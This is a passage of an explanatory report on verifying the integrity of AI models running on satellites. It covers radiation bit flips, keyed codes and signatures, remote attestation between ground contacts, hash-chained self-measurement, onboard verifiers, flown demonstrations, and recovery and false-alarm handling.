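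The number of flips varies considerably around these averages. If flips arrived at random, about 35% of the ten-minute intervals would have none and 28% would have two or more. The South Atlantic Anomaly makes the distribution more uneven. If half of the day's flips occurred during 2.4 hours in the Anomaly, each ten-minute interval there would have about five, so a satellite should check more often during those crossings and once more after leaving.

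CloudScout can process about 1,850 tiles in ten minutes, and a failed check would cast doubt on the results for all of them. A satellite that deletes images should therefore wait until the next check passes before deleting any. Storing the three bands of those tiles until then would take about 1.5 GB at one byte per value.

### Why a plain checksum does not stop an attacker

A hash detects accidental corruption because radiation is very unlikely to change both the weights and the stored hash so that they still match. But an attacker who replaces the weights can also replace the stored hash with the hash of the new weights.

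Flight software may make this easy. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found that common designs treat the programs on a spacecraft as trusted peers and do little to limit what each can do. They wrote a malicious component for NASA's Core Flight System and tested it in five experiments in a NASA simulator. The component misused only the privileges the software legitimately gave it.

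A keyed code, or message authentication code, adds a secret to the calculation:

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\theta)$$

The tag *t* depends on both the weights *θ* and the key *k*, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for different weights. But the satellite needs the key to run the check. An intruder who controls the checking program can read the key, or change the program so that it always reports success. A digital signature prevents the theft of a secret key from the satellite, which needs only a public key to run the check, but the intruder can still change the program.

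The checking program needs hardware protection. *ASSURED* (2018) describes an earlier design called SMART, which keeps the program and its key in read-only memory. The processor lets only that program read the key, and nothing can interrupt the program while it runs. If it could be interrupted, malware could move to a part of memory that the program had already checked.

### Attestation between ground contacts

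Attestation lets someone on the ground check what a satellite is running without trusting most of the satellite's software. Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom (2026), in *Space Fabric*, describe a version for satellites:

1. The verifier, a computer on the ground, sends the satellite a random number that it has not used before.
2. Protected code on the satellite measures the running program by calculating its hash.
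3. The same code signs the hash and the random number with a key that other programs cannot reach.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hash with its own list of approved values.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying a report from before the attack. The verifier holds the reference list, so an intruder on the satellite cannot overwrite it. The operator has to update the list with every new model, or a healthy satellite will fail the test.

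*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which uses attestation on Earth, explains that a valid report is evidence that a system *started* with the approved software. Attestation would not detect a bit flip an hour later unless the protected code measured the program again. An AI model's weights also often sit in an accelerator's own memory, so a hash of the main processor's software doesn't cover them unless the protected code can read that memory too.

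A secret key is also not enough by itself. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) presents signing hardware for aircraft and spacecraft electronics. The hardware generates its keys inside an FPGA and keeps them from the processor, and the paper confirms this on real boards. It still describes remote attestation as "not established", because a compromised processor could replace the FPGA's configuration without the verifier being able to tell.

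Rezabek and colleagues assume that a satellite in low orbit can talk to a ground station for about ten minutes in every 90. An intruder could install an altered model after one contact and restore the approved one before the next. Both reports would look normal, even though the altered model had been running for up to 80 minutes in between.

The satellite can close much of this gap by measuring itself between contacts and chaining the results:

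$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,m_i)$$

Each new value $h_i$ combines the previous one with the latest measurement $m_i$. If a security chip holds the current value and only lets new measurements be added to it, an intruder cannot remove a bad measurement later. At the next contact, the satellite sends its log and a signed copy of the final value, and the verifier recalculates the chain from the log. Stratosphere IPS's *Security of an In-orbit Satellite* proposes a security chip and a hash chain for small satellites, though mainly to protect their data.

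The protected hardware should take the measurements at unpredictable times. If it took them exactly every ten minutes, an intruder could switch models between measurements. With random times averaging ten minutes apart, an altered model that ran for five minutes would have a 39% chance of being detected, and one that ran for half an hour a 95% chance.

Even with a perfect log, the operator learns of a problem only afterwards. To act sooner, the satellite needs a verifier on board. The bus computer could store the approved hashes, request a report from the AI computer every few minutes and stop acting on its outputs if a report fails the check. *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (2025) already has a space-grade processor supervise commercial AI chips, so that the satellite keeps its data if one of them fails. An intruder who controlled the bus could bypass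 such a verifier, so operators on the ground would still need their own reports.

Satellites could also check one another, but each would need to know whether the other's key was still valid. On Earth, software often checks this by querying a server. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) notes that this needs a live connection and proposes moving such services into orbit.

### What has been built

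Space Fabric is the most developed of the recent attestation designs, but no satellite has flown it. Rezabek and colleagues built it on a small ground computer with two security chips from different makers, and both chips must sign each report. Two of the three researchers work for SpaceComputer, the company developing the system, and the third has a joint post there. A demonstration should fly on a Spacemanic satellite in 2027, according to Payload's *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission*.

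The design also tries to prove that a program is running in orbit rather than on a copy of the satellite's computer on Earth. Several ground stations question the satellite directly and endorse its key. The satellite needs five endorsements to tolerate two dishonest stations and one hijacked radio link. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the satellite can relay the questions to a computer on the ground and return the answers in time. They also assume that nobody can break into the protected part of the processor, and their design cannot stop an intruder from cutting that part off from the radio.

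Given those assumptions, the company's chief executive, Daniel Bar, goes too far when he says, as quoted in Payload, that "there is no way to tamper with it".

Simpler tools have already been used in orbit. Li and colleagues used SateLight to update programs on the satellite BUPT-2 and to restore earlier versions. They report that every update arrived correctly and that sending only the changes cut transmission time by 57% on average. This is good evidence for one method of recovery, but it does not show that a running model stays intact afterwards.

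In August 2026, Shield AI and Sedaro announced that Shield AI's Hivemind software had managed operations on a NOVI Space satellite, as donmcgee (2026) reports in *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*. Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite* adds that predictive models let operators validate Hivemind's decisions before the satellite carries them out. This validation checks the software's outputs, and the coverage gives no detection rate. There appears to be no published case of a satellite continuously attesting the weights of a running AI model.

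### Recovery and false alarms

The right response depends on which check failed. If a checksum fails, the computer can repeat the calculation, because a one-off error will probably not recur. Granat and colleagues note that the checksums also identify which items are affected, so the computer can repeat only those. If the hash of the weights is wrong, the satellite should reload them from a clean copy and process the recent inputs again. If the hash is right but the model repeatedly gives the wrong output for a test input, the hardware or the code is more likely the cause, and reloading the weights won't help.

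Reloading the weights may not undo damage elsewhere in the system. A docking spacecraft's Kalman filter builds on earlier distance estimates, so a few bad ones can affect its predictions even after the network has recovered. Wang, Deng and colleagues recommend rejecting faulty outputs and restoring a consistent state. For the docking spacecraft, that would mean restoring the filter's values from before the fault or measuring the target again.

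If the weights match the approved file but the answers are bad, the results suggest a flaw in the approved version, and rolling back to an earlier model makes sense. If the clean copy fails verification, the satellite must not run it. The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-IT-3* sets this rule for a spacecraft's startup software, which must begin a recovery routine instead. When no trusted model is left, the satellite can use a simpler response, such as keeping every image or backing away from the docking target.

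A check that rarely raises false alarms can still produce mostly false ones if real faults are rarer. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.9\%$$

So about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. This would be acceptable for an image filter, which could simply keep 1% more images. It would be intolerable if every alarm put the whole satellite into fail-safe mode. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* describes a fail-safe mode in which the satellite abandons its plan, shuts down everything non-essential, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for experts on the ground.

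Operators can reserve that response for failures that persist. After a first alarm, the satellite could repeat the calculation, which takes a fraction of a second. If a temporary fault caused the alarm, the second result will normally pass. If the second result also fails, the satellite can reload the model and try the test input, then switch the model off if that test fails. A failed attestation needs a quicker response, because an intruder could use the delay to do more damage, but switching off the AI computer is usually enough and leaves the bus under the operator's control.
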